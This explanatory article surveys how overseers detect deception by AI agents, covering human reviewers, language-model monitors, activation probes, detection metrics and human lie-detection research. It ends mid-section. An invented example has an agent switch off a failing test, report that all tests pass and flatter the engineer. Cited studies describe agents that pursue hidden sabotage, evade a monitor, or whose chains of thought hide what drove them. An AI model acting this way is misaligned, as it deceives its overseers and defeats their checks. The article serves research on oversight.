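# Detecting deception in AI reasoning: human reviewers, language-model monitors and activation probes

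## What there is to detect, and how a detector is scored

Deception detection in AI means identifying when an AI system makes a claim despite having evidence that it is false, or conceals what it is doing. This became a practical concern when companies began running language models as agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and work alongside other agents on long tasks with little supervision. Each run leaves a full transcript of the model's instructions, actions and outputs, along with any reasoning text the developer keeps. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that overseers need these transcripts to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, and that a flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

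An overseer who needs to find the deceptive transcripts in a pile can use three kinds of detector: human reviewers, monitors and probes. A monitor is a language model that reads another model's transcript and scores how suspicious it looks. A probe is a small classifier that picks up a property such as lying from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text.

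### Lies, deception and their look-alikes

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner under interrogation tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is elsewhere. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner lied even though his statement happened to be true.

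The traditional philosophical definition also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement. Researchers who test lie detectors on language models often drop this requirement. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a model as lying when it makes a false statement that it believes is false, and they note that everyday usage typically also requires an intent to deceive. Without this requirement, testers don't have to establish the model's hidden intent, only its hidden belief, which is already difficult.

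Deception is causing, or trying to cause, a false belief. It can be done by lying, by leaving something out, or by saying something true with a misleading emphasis. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but misleading, because she went out with him the night before. The encyclopedia points out that "deceive" is strictly a success verb, so Mary has deceived John only if he comes to hold the false belief. But an overseer of AI systems also needs to know about failed attempts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) therefore defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make another party believe something false to bring about some outcome.

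An invented case shows how much else can look like deception. A firm asks an AI agent to speed up its invoicing program. The instructions mention in passing that the firm's founder wrote a caching library called Larch, and the engineer who designed the program adds that he has always found his design rather elegant. In its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts, the agent compares Larch with a rival library and picks Larch for its speed. It rewrites the code and runs the forty tests, and one fails. The agent writes in its chain of thought that it will switch off the failing test and report a full pass, and it does so. In its closing message, it tells the engineer that all forty tests pass, that the original design was elegant and needed few changes, and that Larch was the faster library. It also says that Larch dates from 2019, when the correct year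 is 2021.

The claim about the tests is both a lie and deceptive, because the agent had just seen a test fail. If it had written that every test in the final run passed, it would have deceived the engineer without lying.

The date is an honest error, the kind people call a hallucination when a language model makes it. The record contains no evidence that the agent had the right year and gave the wrong one.

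The compliment is harder to classify. Training can reward a model for agreeing with people, and the resulting habit of telling users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. The compliment was also a lie if the model had judged the design to be poor. If the model had formed no judgement, the compliment was not a lie, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025) discusses such output as "bullshit", meaning talk produced with indifference to the truth.

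Suppose the firm repeats the task twenty times without the remark about the founder, and the agent picks the rival library instead of Larch in eighteen of them. Then the remark drove the original choice, and the chain of thought left it out. Researchers call such a chain of thought unfaithful. It is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer, but the model may not have known about the omission, just as a shopper may take the jar at eye level without knowing that its position influenced the choice.

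The same false statement can have different causes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack good information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have mixed evidence and agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Shi and colleagues call all three cases deception because they define it by its effect on the recipient, so even a hallucinated citation counts. A narrower definition that excludes unknowing errors is more useful for detection. A model that doesn't know it is wrong isn't concealing anything, so the truth can't be found in its reasoning or activations. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about a model whose training data end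 before the event it is describing.

They also distinguish strategic deception from other kinds, drawing on research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it has no need to go out may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Only the poker player's bluff is strategic, because she chooses it based on what she expects her opponent to believe. To tell strategic deception from learned behaviour, one has to vary the situation, for instance by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical.

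It can be hard to tell whether an AI system is being strategically deceptive. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the decision. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model began describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned the concealment, or it may have acquired a reflex for harsher adjectives. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex, and think it unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag it. The bank would want to know about the bias in either case, but it could find out by comparing summaries across nationalities, without using a deception detector.

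They set sycophancy aside for similar reasons. Developers can measure it from behaviour and train models to do it less, whereas a model that deceives strategically might work against the measurement. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (FAR.AI is an AI safety research organisation) reports that researchers rated sycophancy datasets and transcripts of models simply instructed to lie poorly as tests for detectors. They thought both were too easy or too far from realistic deception to be informative.

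Existing benchmarks of model deception test some kinds of deception far more than others. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading. A detector could therefore do well on most of these benchmarks without ever being tested on answers like Mary's.

### What each detector can read

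There are three kinds of evidence: the model's outputs and actions (its messages, the commands it ran, the files it changed), its chain of thought, and its activations. People and monitors read text, so they can use the outputs and actions, as well as the chain of thought if the developer shares it. Probes read activations, so running one requires access to the model's internals. In practice, only the developer has that access, unless it has published the model's weights.

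In the invoicing case, a careful reader can detect the lie by comparing the closing message with the recorded command that switched off the test. The chain of thought makes this quicker and settles whether the model intended to deceive. A reader with only the closing message would have no evidence of the lie. For the compliment, no text in the record shows what the model thought of the design, but a probe might in principle help if the activations carry some trace of an unspoken assessment. The firm discovered the influence of the founder's remark only by running the task again, which is an experiment on the model that no detector can perform with a single transcript.

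OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* therefore treats monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can judge a model's conduct from such evidence, as depending on both the monitor and the model. It increases when the monitor is smarter and decreases when the model's thoughts are harder to understand.

Overseers now typically have one leading model review the actions and reasoning text of another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It is doubtful whether they can keep relying on this text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on AISI's tests of models before release and finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026),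 Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied two proxies for monitorability: how well models reason without writing a chain of thought, and how far they can control what they write in one. Models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers say both proxies are imperfect, but they expect the chain of thought to become a worse guide as models grow more intelligent.

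FAR.AI's deception team sees such limits as a reason to study model internals. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that text-only methods have structural limitations and that a model's internal representations are more promising. The speaker in a talk that FAR.AI hosted, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, is more hopeful about text. The speaker suspects that researchers overstate unfaithfulness because they study it on tasks easy enough for the model to do without its chain of thought, and holds that models are often quite faithful on really difficult tasks. The two positions are partly compatible, because a model that has to reason in writing to do a difficult task can leave little of that reasoning out of the text. As models get better at working without written reasoning, they can leave out more.

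### Rates, thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors give each transcript a score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest cases not flagged, so a detector that guesses at random gets 50 percent.

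AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two deceptive transcripts score 9 and 4, and three honest ones score 6, 2 and 1. The deceptive transcript scores higher in five of the six possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. With a threshold of 8, the detector catches one of the two deceptive transcripts and flags no honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75 percent. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches both deceptive transcripts but wrongly flags one of the three honest ones, which raises balanced accuracy to 83 percent without changing the ranking or the AUROC.

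### When deception is rare

None of these measures changes with the base rate, the share of all cases that are deceptive. This is convenient for researchers, whose test sets have very different base rates. But the overseer also wants to know a detector's precision, the probability that a flagged transcript is deceptive, which depends heavily on the base rate.

If 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, a detector with a true positive rate of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 70 of the deceptive transcripts and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. About 41 percent of its flags are right. If only 10 of the 10,000 are deceptive, the same detector flags 7 of them and about 100 honest transcripts, so about 6.5 percent of its flags are right.

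| Deceptive transcripts in 10,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 50 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| 10 | 7 | about 100 | 6.5% |

Many test sets resemble the top row. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in language models, gives the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule. With *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

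precision = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

The study used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a judge. On an evenly split test set for one category of hidden intention, the judge caught 99 percent of cases, and 82 percent of its flags were right. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 22 percent. At a base rate of 5 percent, the judge's precision would fall to about 19 percent.

Psychologists call neglecting this effect the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misconduct before it happens, guards against it in its scoring. It counts a monitor as informative only if the monitor catches at least 75 percent of the bad cases and at least 70 percent of its flags are right at a base rate of 8 percent. The 8 percent is the rate of malicious requests from users, the nearest available stand-in for misconduct by models. By the formula,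 a monitor that catches exactly 75 percent must keep its false positive rate below about 2.8 percent.

When deception is rare, false positives lower precision more than missed deception does. In the pile with 100 deceptive transcripts, if a detector caught all of them at the same 1 percent false positive rate, about half its flags would be correct. If the true positive rate instead stayed at 70 percent and the false positive rate fell to 0.5 percent, 59 percent of the flags would be correct.

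The false positive rate also depends on which honest cases the detector meets. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this for agents that an attacker has taken over, a related problem to which the same calculation applies. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, one detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when its threshold was set to catch 80 percent of attacks and attacks made up 2 percent of runs. Its precision was 11.7 percent when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all of them were hard cases. An overseer whose honest agents often do things that look odd should therefore expect a false positive rate higher than the published one.

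### Why one accuracy figure cannot rank detectors

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is useless for rare events. With 100 deceptive transcripts in 10,000, the detector in the example gets 9,871 verdicts right, fewer than the 9,900 it would get right by never flagging anything.

Balanced accuracy avoids that absurdity, but it gives a percentage point of true positive rate the same weight as a percentage point of false positive rate, which overseers seldom would. The example detector has a balanced accuracy of 84.5 percent. So does a looser detector that catches 95 percent of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 26 percent of honest ones, which on the same pile means 95 deceptive transcripts and 2,574 honest ones. If a person spends ten minutes on each flag, the looser detector creates about 445 hours of work, compared with about 28 for the strict one, but it misses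 only 5 deceptive transcripts instead of 30. If scarce experts must review every flag, only the strict detector is practical. The looser one may be better if a flag only triggers a second reading by a cheap model, or if a single miss could be catastrophic.

AUROC has a different weakness because it summarises the ranking over all thresholds, while an overseer has to use a single one. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on models that they had trained to lie. They set each threshold in advance so that the probe would flag 1 percent of a set of ordinary responses. With these thresholds, median balanced accuracy was 0.52 for one probe and 0.65 for the other, although both had a median AUROC of 0.75.

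Small errors in setting a threshold can matter as much as the detector's design. When the same team rebuilt a well-known probe published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, they found an error in the released code. It set the threshold using the scores of single tokens (words or pieces of words), but the method called for the scores of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the true positive rate on one dataset from 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

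A more practical way to compare detectors is to fix how much people can review and measure how much each detector finds within that limit. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) does this for agents that report success on tasks they have failed, whether the false report is a lie or an honest mistake. With 10 percent of runs sent to human review, a lightweight detector built on the structure of the run found 72 percent of the false reports, while the best language-model judge found 13 percent. Half of the lightweight detector's flags were false alarms. The result covers only one benchmark and one kind of failure, but an overseer with a fixed number of reviewers can use this kind of figure directly.

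The overseer rarely knows the base rate, however. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on deepfake fraud, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, and adds that checking only at high-value decision points can raise the effective base rate. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts come from high-stakes work and that these include 80 of the 100 deceptive ones. If the example detector runs only on those 1,000, it flags 56 deceptive transcripts and about 9 honest ones, so 86 percent of its flags are right. However, nobody checks the other 9,000 transcripts, which contain 20 deceptive ones.

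## How well people judge the lies of other people

Psychologists were testing how well people detect lies by 1941. Nearly all of that work concerns lies that people tell each other. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 speakers.

In a typical study, about 41 judges each saw or heard 16 strangers, half of whom were lying. Each stranger spoke for less than a minute, and the judge then called the statement a truth or a lie. Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained the judges, let them judge people they knew, or gave them an aid such as a polygraph.

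On average, the judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of the truths and 47 percent of the lies, so as lie detectors they had a true positive rate of 47 percent and a false positive rate of 39 percent. The averages for separate groups of judges ranged from 31 to 73 percent, but the extremes came from studies with few judgments, where chance affects the average most. The study with the most judgments, more than 10,000, found an average of 54.3 percent.

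Suppose a reviewer with these rates read the earlier set of 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them deceptive. The reviewer would catch 47 of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly flag about 3,861 honest ones. Only about 1 percent of the flags would be right, which is hardly better than picking transcripts at random. Checking all the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 650 hours. This is only an illustration, because the judges were not reading AI text. They also mostly faced equal numbers of truths and lies, and might have accused fewer people if they had known that lies were rare.

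Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, objects to treating 54 percent accuracy as no better than chance. The same data give an effect size, *d*, of about 0.41, which is the gap between how often people believe truths and how often they believe lies, divided by a measure of how much the judges differ from one another. Bond and DePaulo estimate that an effect of this size is larger than 60 percent of those that social psychologists study. Levine is responding to researchers who say that unconscious or indirect measures work better. One such measure, how confident judges feel in their verdicts, has a *d* of 0.30, which looks impressive next to "54 percent" but is smaller than the 0.41 for direct judgments.

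Levine is right about the comparison, but a respectable *d* doesn't make a single verdict reliable. It shows that judges' average accuracy is above chance by a fair amount relative to the differences among judges. An overseer has to tell individual transcripts apart, so *d′* is a better guide. This measure from signal detection theory describes how far apart lies and truths are in apparent honesty. Bond and DePaulo found an average *d′* of 0.24, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57 if the apparent honesty of lies and of truths follows bell curves of equal width.

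### Why accuracy is low

People around the world expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact. *Cues to deception* (2003), by DePaulo and colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates of how well 158 such cues distinguish liars from truth-tellers. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling, but many of the behaviours had little or no discernible link to lying. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite a median effect of *d* = 0.10 across 88 behavioural cues, which means that the distributions for liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96 percent on a typical cue.

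Judges might do badly because they look at the wrong cues, or because lying produces few visible signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), by Hartwig and Bond, compared these explanations in four meta-analyses. Levine cites their work as evidence that the lack of valid cues matters more. If so, teaching people about cues should help little, and *I Told You So!*, a study from January 2026, is consistent with this. Participants who knew more about which cues are accurate were modestly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies. However, few participants held many accurate beliefs about cues, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

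Cues also vary from one speaker to the next. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, notes that some honest people, including some on the autism spectrum, habitually come across as dishonest. He adds that he has no visual memory himself, so he cannot honestly give a visually detailed description of something he witnessed. In Bond and DePaulo's data, speakers with a special motive to convince the judges looked less truthful, whether or not they were lying. Judges who saw only video believed 47 percent of these speakers, compared with 54 percent of speakers with no such motive.

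The other obstacle is truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are. Judges called about 56 percent of statements true, although usually only half were. In *Truth Default Theory*, Levine explains the bias by proposing that people believe what they hear, without even considering that they perhaps shouldn't, unless something triggers suspicion. He considers this sensible, since most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without trust. In his first experiment, even participants he had made suspicious still leaned towards belief. Bond and DePaulo suspect that laboratory studies understate the bias, because asking for a verdict already raises the possibility of a lie.

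Other psychologists think the bias depends more on circumstances. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) describes an account by Street in which people rely on what they know about a situation when the statement itself contains few clues to whether it is true. Where they expect lies, they should lean towards disbelief. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* (Schindler and Reinhard, 2015) describes the bias as the result of weighing the harm of a wrong accusation against the harm of believing a liar. Wrongly accusing a friend may end the friendship, while a police officer may think it worse to believe a liar. The paper cites studies in which police officers and prisoners showed the opposite bias and called too many statements lies.

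These accounts all imply that an overseer who makes reviewers more suspicious is in effect lowering a detector's threshold, so the reviewers will catch more lies but also accuse more honest speakers. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where judges recognised more of the lies, they tended to recognise fewer of the truths, and that how often judges said "true" was unrelated to their overall accuracy. Stel and colleagues argued in 2020 that distrust reduces accuracy by making people fall back on false beliefs about cues. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, finds this implausible because most cues are uninformative, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not below it.

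Professional experience doesn't help much either. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which students or other laypeople judged the same statements as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors or others whose work exposes them to lies. The professionals had no advantage. Across the whole literature, they scored about one point higher than laypeople, but the gap disappeared after Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between studies. The professionals were more sceptical, judging 52 percent of statements true, compared with 56 percent for laypeople.

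### How lies come to light

Levine argues that the 54 percent figure holds only when the judge must decide on the spot, truths and lies are equally common, and the speaker's behavior is the only evidence. Outside the laboratory, people can look for other evidence.

In 2002, Park and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had discovered and how they had discovered it. Junger and colleagues report that 32 percent had learned of the lie from a third party, 18 percent from physical evidence, 8 percent from an unprompted confession, and others from some combination of these. Only about 15 percent had caught the lie as the speaker told it. About 60 percent had found out more than a day later, and 40 percent more than a week later. Because the study covered only discovered lies, these figures do not show how many lies people miss.

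Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud, most of it online, and 958 of them had met an attempt without falling for it. Of these near victims, 69 percent said they had recognised the fraud, and only 8 percent had looked for more information. Recognising the fraud was associated with a lower chance of becoming a victim, while every other strategy, including distrust and looking for information, was associated with a higher one. This suggests that knowing the tricks beforehand protects people better than general wariness. Checking is not necessarily harmful, since people may start to check only when a convincing fraud has already drawn them in.

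### Methods that raise accuracy

Levine advises people to ignore how a speaker comes across and pay attention to what the statement means. He distinguishes countable cues, such as the number of details in an alibi, from content, which people have to understand. Judging whether those details fit the known facts is a matter of content and takes background knowledge. He gives the example of an article that reports 36 percent accuracy at detecting lies. Any reader can see that this is poor, but it takes knowledge of the field to see that it is also improbable. The figure is three standard deviations below the average in Bond and DePaulo's data, and few known mechanisms could push accuracy so far below chance.

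He therefore recommends investigating before interviewing. An interviewer who already knows the facts can ask open questions with checkable answers, check them, and revise the verdict as more evidence comes in. Preparation also allows a technique called the strategic use of evidence. Suppose a camera has recorded a suspect in a shop. The interviewer asks how the suspect spent the afternoon but doesn't mention the recording. An innocent suspect has little reason to leave out the shop, while a guilty one may deny having been there and so contradict the recording.

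In his own reviews, Levine counts more than two dozen experiments since 2006 in which people detected lies much better by methods other than watching for cues. He advocates these methods, but there is good reason to think they should work, because they give the judge better evidence, which practice at watching faces cannot do.

Verschuere and colleagues tested a simpler method for judges who know nothing about the case. They told people to ignore everything except one good cue, usually how detailed a statement was. According to *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, the reasoning behind this cue is that inventing a convincing, detailed account is harder than giving a true one.

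In two of their nine studies, 338 people recruited online rated written alibis. One group judged honesty in any way they liked, another rated only the amount of detail, and a third rated only how verifiable the details were. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each alibi. The honesty judgments separated true alibis from false ones with an AUROC of 0.61 in one study and 0.53 in the other, while the ratings of detail and verifiability had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.75. When the researchers chose a threshold on one study's data and applied it to the other's, the single-cue ratings classified 65 to 70 percent of alibis correctly, and the honesty judgments 50 to 52 percent. Accuracy depended on the cue. In another study, people who rated how often speakers looked away could barely tell liars from truth-tellers.

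The most striking result came from live interviews, in which four interviewers scored 44 people for detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored six or more. They were right about 91 percent of the honest people and 67 percent of the liars. Judges with those rates would catch 67 of the 100 deceptive transcripts in the pile of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 890 honest ones. About 7 percent of their flags would be right, roughly six times the figure for unaided judges. However, only 23 interviewees were honest, so the false positive rate is based on mistakes about two people.

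Later work has weakened the claim that one cue is better than several. Verschuere and colleagues had found that people given a single cue and an explicit decision rule were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for people who considered four cues, one of which was detail. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the experiment with 549 people and found accuracies of 67 and 64 percent. They count this as a successful replication, but the evidence is very weak, since their data were only 1.23 times as likely if the difference was real as if there was none. Without the explicit rule, the single-cue group did slightly worse than the four-cue group, so an earlier result in favour of the single cue did not replicate. But all the groups did much better than 54 percent. Directing people to the content of a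 statement may well be what helps, and the number of cues may matter little.

Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022), in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, accept that detail is the most diagnostic verbal cue but call it unsuitable for practical use. Researchers usually measure it by transcribing an interview and counting the separate pieces of information, which a border guard has no time to do. The live interviews partly answer this objection, because the interviewers only gave an impression on a ten-point scale. *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* reports a more worrying result, from native Arabic speakers who judged an interview in their own language. Of those who saw a deceptive interviewee, 43 percent recognised the deception without special instructions, but only 23 percent did so when told to look for detail. The study used a single deceptive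 interviewee, who may have been an unusually detailed liar, but an overseer could meet such a liar too and would then be misled by a rule that trusts detail.

### What carries over to AI text

Someone reading an AI transcript has no face or voice to judge, but research on people suggests that this is not a great disadvantage. Bond and DePaulo pooled ten experimental comparisons and found that people told lies from truths better with a written transcript than with video alone. Accuracy with transcripts did not differ significantly from accuracy with sound recordings or video with sound. Readers also cannot mistake an honest speaker's nervous appearance for a sign of lying.

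More important, a transcript gives reviewers evidence they can check, whereas the laboratory judges had to decide at once and could check nothing. In the invoicing case, the log already contains the command that switched off the failing test, and people usually have to wait days or weeks for physical evidence of that kind. The 54 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast for a reviewer who has the log and the time to use it, though it may be a better one for a reviewer who reads only the closing messages and judges them by how they sound.

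Checking can show whether a statement is false, but not whether it is a lie. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* notes that politicians may believe what they say even when it is clearly untrue. Checking also doesn't help with the agent's compliment, which no log entry could contradict, or with a misleading statement that is literally true.

Detail is a much more doubtful sign of honesty in AI text than in human speech. To the extent that it works on people, it works because inventing a full account takes effort. A language model can produce a precise but invented citation as fluently as a real one, so there is no obvious reason for its false statements to be less detailed than its true ones. None of the experiments on detail tested the cue on AI text. However, Vrij, Fisher and Leal's practical objection mostly doesn't apply to AI text, because the transcript already exists and software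 can count whatever the overseer wants to count.

Strategic questioning could be adapted for models. A reviewer can ask a model about a run before revealing what the log contains, as an interviewer might question a suspect before revealing a camera recording. But a fresh copy of the model has no record of the run beyond what the reviewer gives it, so unlike a suspect, it may have to guess what happened. Reviewers have an advantage over the police because a developer can often rerun the task, as the firm did when it left out the remark about its founder.

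It is harder to say whether truth bias carries over to judgments of AI agents. Levine explains the bias by people's need to cooperate and the honesty of most human speakers, and neither reason applies directly to an AI agent. On Street's account, reviewers would rely on their general beliefs about AI systems, so the bias could go either way. If Schindler and Reinhard are right, much depends on the consequences of each kind of error for the reviewer, so someone who has to defend every flag to a busy engineering team will be inclined to believe the agent.

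The poor record of professionals is also less discouraging than it looks, because police officers who watch short clips of strangers cannot use what they would know about a real case. An engineer who has maintained the invoicing program for years may remember, when she reads the transcript, that one of the forty tests tends to break whenever anyone changes the caching code, and ask why it passed this time.

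## How well people judge AI reasoning and transcripts

The engineer has the advantage of knowing the program. In the few experiments where people have judged AI transcripts, most knew much less about the work they were judging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing people with a monitor directly. It gave both the same transcripts and asked whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

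### People and a monitor on the same transcripts

The 306 transcripts came from three earlier tests. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor had secret instructions to get the user to do something unsafe, such as click a suspicious link or run obscure code. In Web of Lies, an assistant defended wrong answers to factual questions. In SHADE-Arena, an agent did a routine task, such as organising emails, while secretly trying to do something harmful, such as leaking information. About two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive. Xu and colleagues removed the secret instructions and the reasoning text, because they had found that the reasoning text made deception too easy for both people and AI to detect.

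The human judges were paid online workers with some experience of evaluating AI but no special expertise. They spent about three minutes per item on average, and could search the web or consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. The monitor was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. For each transcript, the human verdict was the majority view of up to three people, and the monitor's verdict was the majority of its 20 answers.

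| Source of transcripts | Number scored | People correct | GPT-5-mini correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |

The human judges beat the model on Hidden Agenda by only one transcript. Across all three sets, the judges were right about 66 percent of the time and the model about 73 percent. About 66 percent of the full collection was deceptive, so a detector that flagged everything would have done about as well as the judges. On SHADE-Arena, that detector would have beaten both the judges and the model. The judges scored 42 percent there, so they must have labeled many of the deceptive runs as normal.

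Some of the SHADE-Arena errors may come from the labels. A run counted as honest if the agent finished its routine task but not the harmful one. An agent that tried to leak information and failed could therefore qualify, and a reader who flagged the attempt would be marked wrong. Hidden Agenda may have been too easy because another model wrote most of each honest conversation, which could have given the judges a stylistic clue.

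The human judges and the model made different mistakes. In Hidden Agenda, people caught cases where the tutor steered the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model caught suspicious links presented as educational resources. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised misconduct that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at noticing details such as an agent allocating the wrong amounts in an otherwise routine operation. The two disagreed on 60 percent of the SHADE-Arena transcripts. The model's confidence did not predict which of its verdicts were wrong (AUROC of about 0.50), so an overseer could not use it to choose which cases to pass to people.

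Other studies compare people and monitors without testing the people. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a monitor flagged 89 percent of the answers that most human annotators had called deceptive, and 94 percent of its flags matched their verdict. But the researchers treated the human verdicts as correct and left out cases that the annotators found unclear. An answer that fooled both the annotators and the monitor would have counted as a success for the monitor.

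### What readers make of a chain of thought

Reasoning text could plausibly have helped Xu's judges, since anyone who reads the invoicing agent's chain of thought can see that it planned to report a false pass. But a chain of thought often contains no such admission, and the reader has to work out how the text led to the action.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced a later one. To establish the correct answers, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the question and all the other earlier sentences, and had the model write the later sentence again. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the new version differed in meaning from the original.

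The researchers set the model to always choose its most probable next word, so that random variation could not produce a difference. A second language model rated how similar the two versions were from 0 to 10. Scores of 2 or less counted as a change, scores of 8 or more counted as no change, and the researchers discarded everything in between. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written it again.

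They then asked 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about chains of thought that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote while solving school arithmetic problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. A hint showed how the target began when that sentence was missing.

The participants chose the right sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 percent. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often or spent longer on a question. Accuracy was 38 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 percent for Qwen-3. Pooling the answers helped only a little. At least half of the participants agreed on an answer for half of the questions, and that answer was right 40 percent of the time.

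One of the problems is to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model first writes that James is doing sprints (option A), restates the numbers in the problem (option B) and writes that it needs the weekly total. Then it writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" (option C) and "First, let's understand the components here" (option D). The next sentence is about the number of sessions, and the one after that is the target: "Each sprint is 60 meters."

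The correct answer is C, although B looks right because it contains the 60 metres. When the researchers deleted C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Deleting B did not change the target sentence, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

The example also shows how narrow the test is. A sentence counts as influential only if deleting it alone makes a difference, so a fact that appears twice may not count even if the model used it. Option C may have affected only the order in which the model set out the sum, which an overseer would seldom care about. Readers did better on some questions where the link was explicit. In one, the model writes "Let me calculate 25% of 16" and shortly afterwards writes that 16 divided by 4 is 4. The most popular choice on that question was correct.

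The models in this study solved every problem correctly and weren't concealing anything, so it didn't test whether people can spot lies. A reviewer who reads the agent's plan to report a full pass doesn't need to know which earlier sentence prompted it. The result matters when the reviewer wants to explain the agent's behaviour, for instance by saying it chose Larch because of the speed comparison in its chain of thought. A reader's impression is weak evidence for such a claim, and an unfaithful chain of thought can mislead a monitor in the same way. Levy and colleagues recommend investigating reasoning text instead of taking it at face value. If the firm can run the model itself, it could adapt their method by deleting the speed comparison and checking whether the agent still picks Larch.

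### Explanations that persuade

A reviewer might also use the chain of thought to judge whether the final answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this with difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would usually be unable to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

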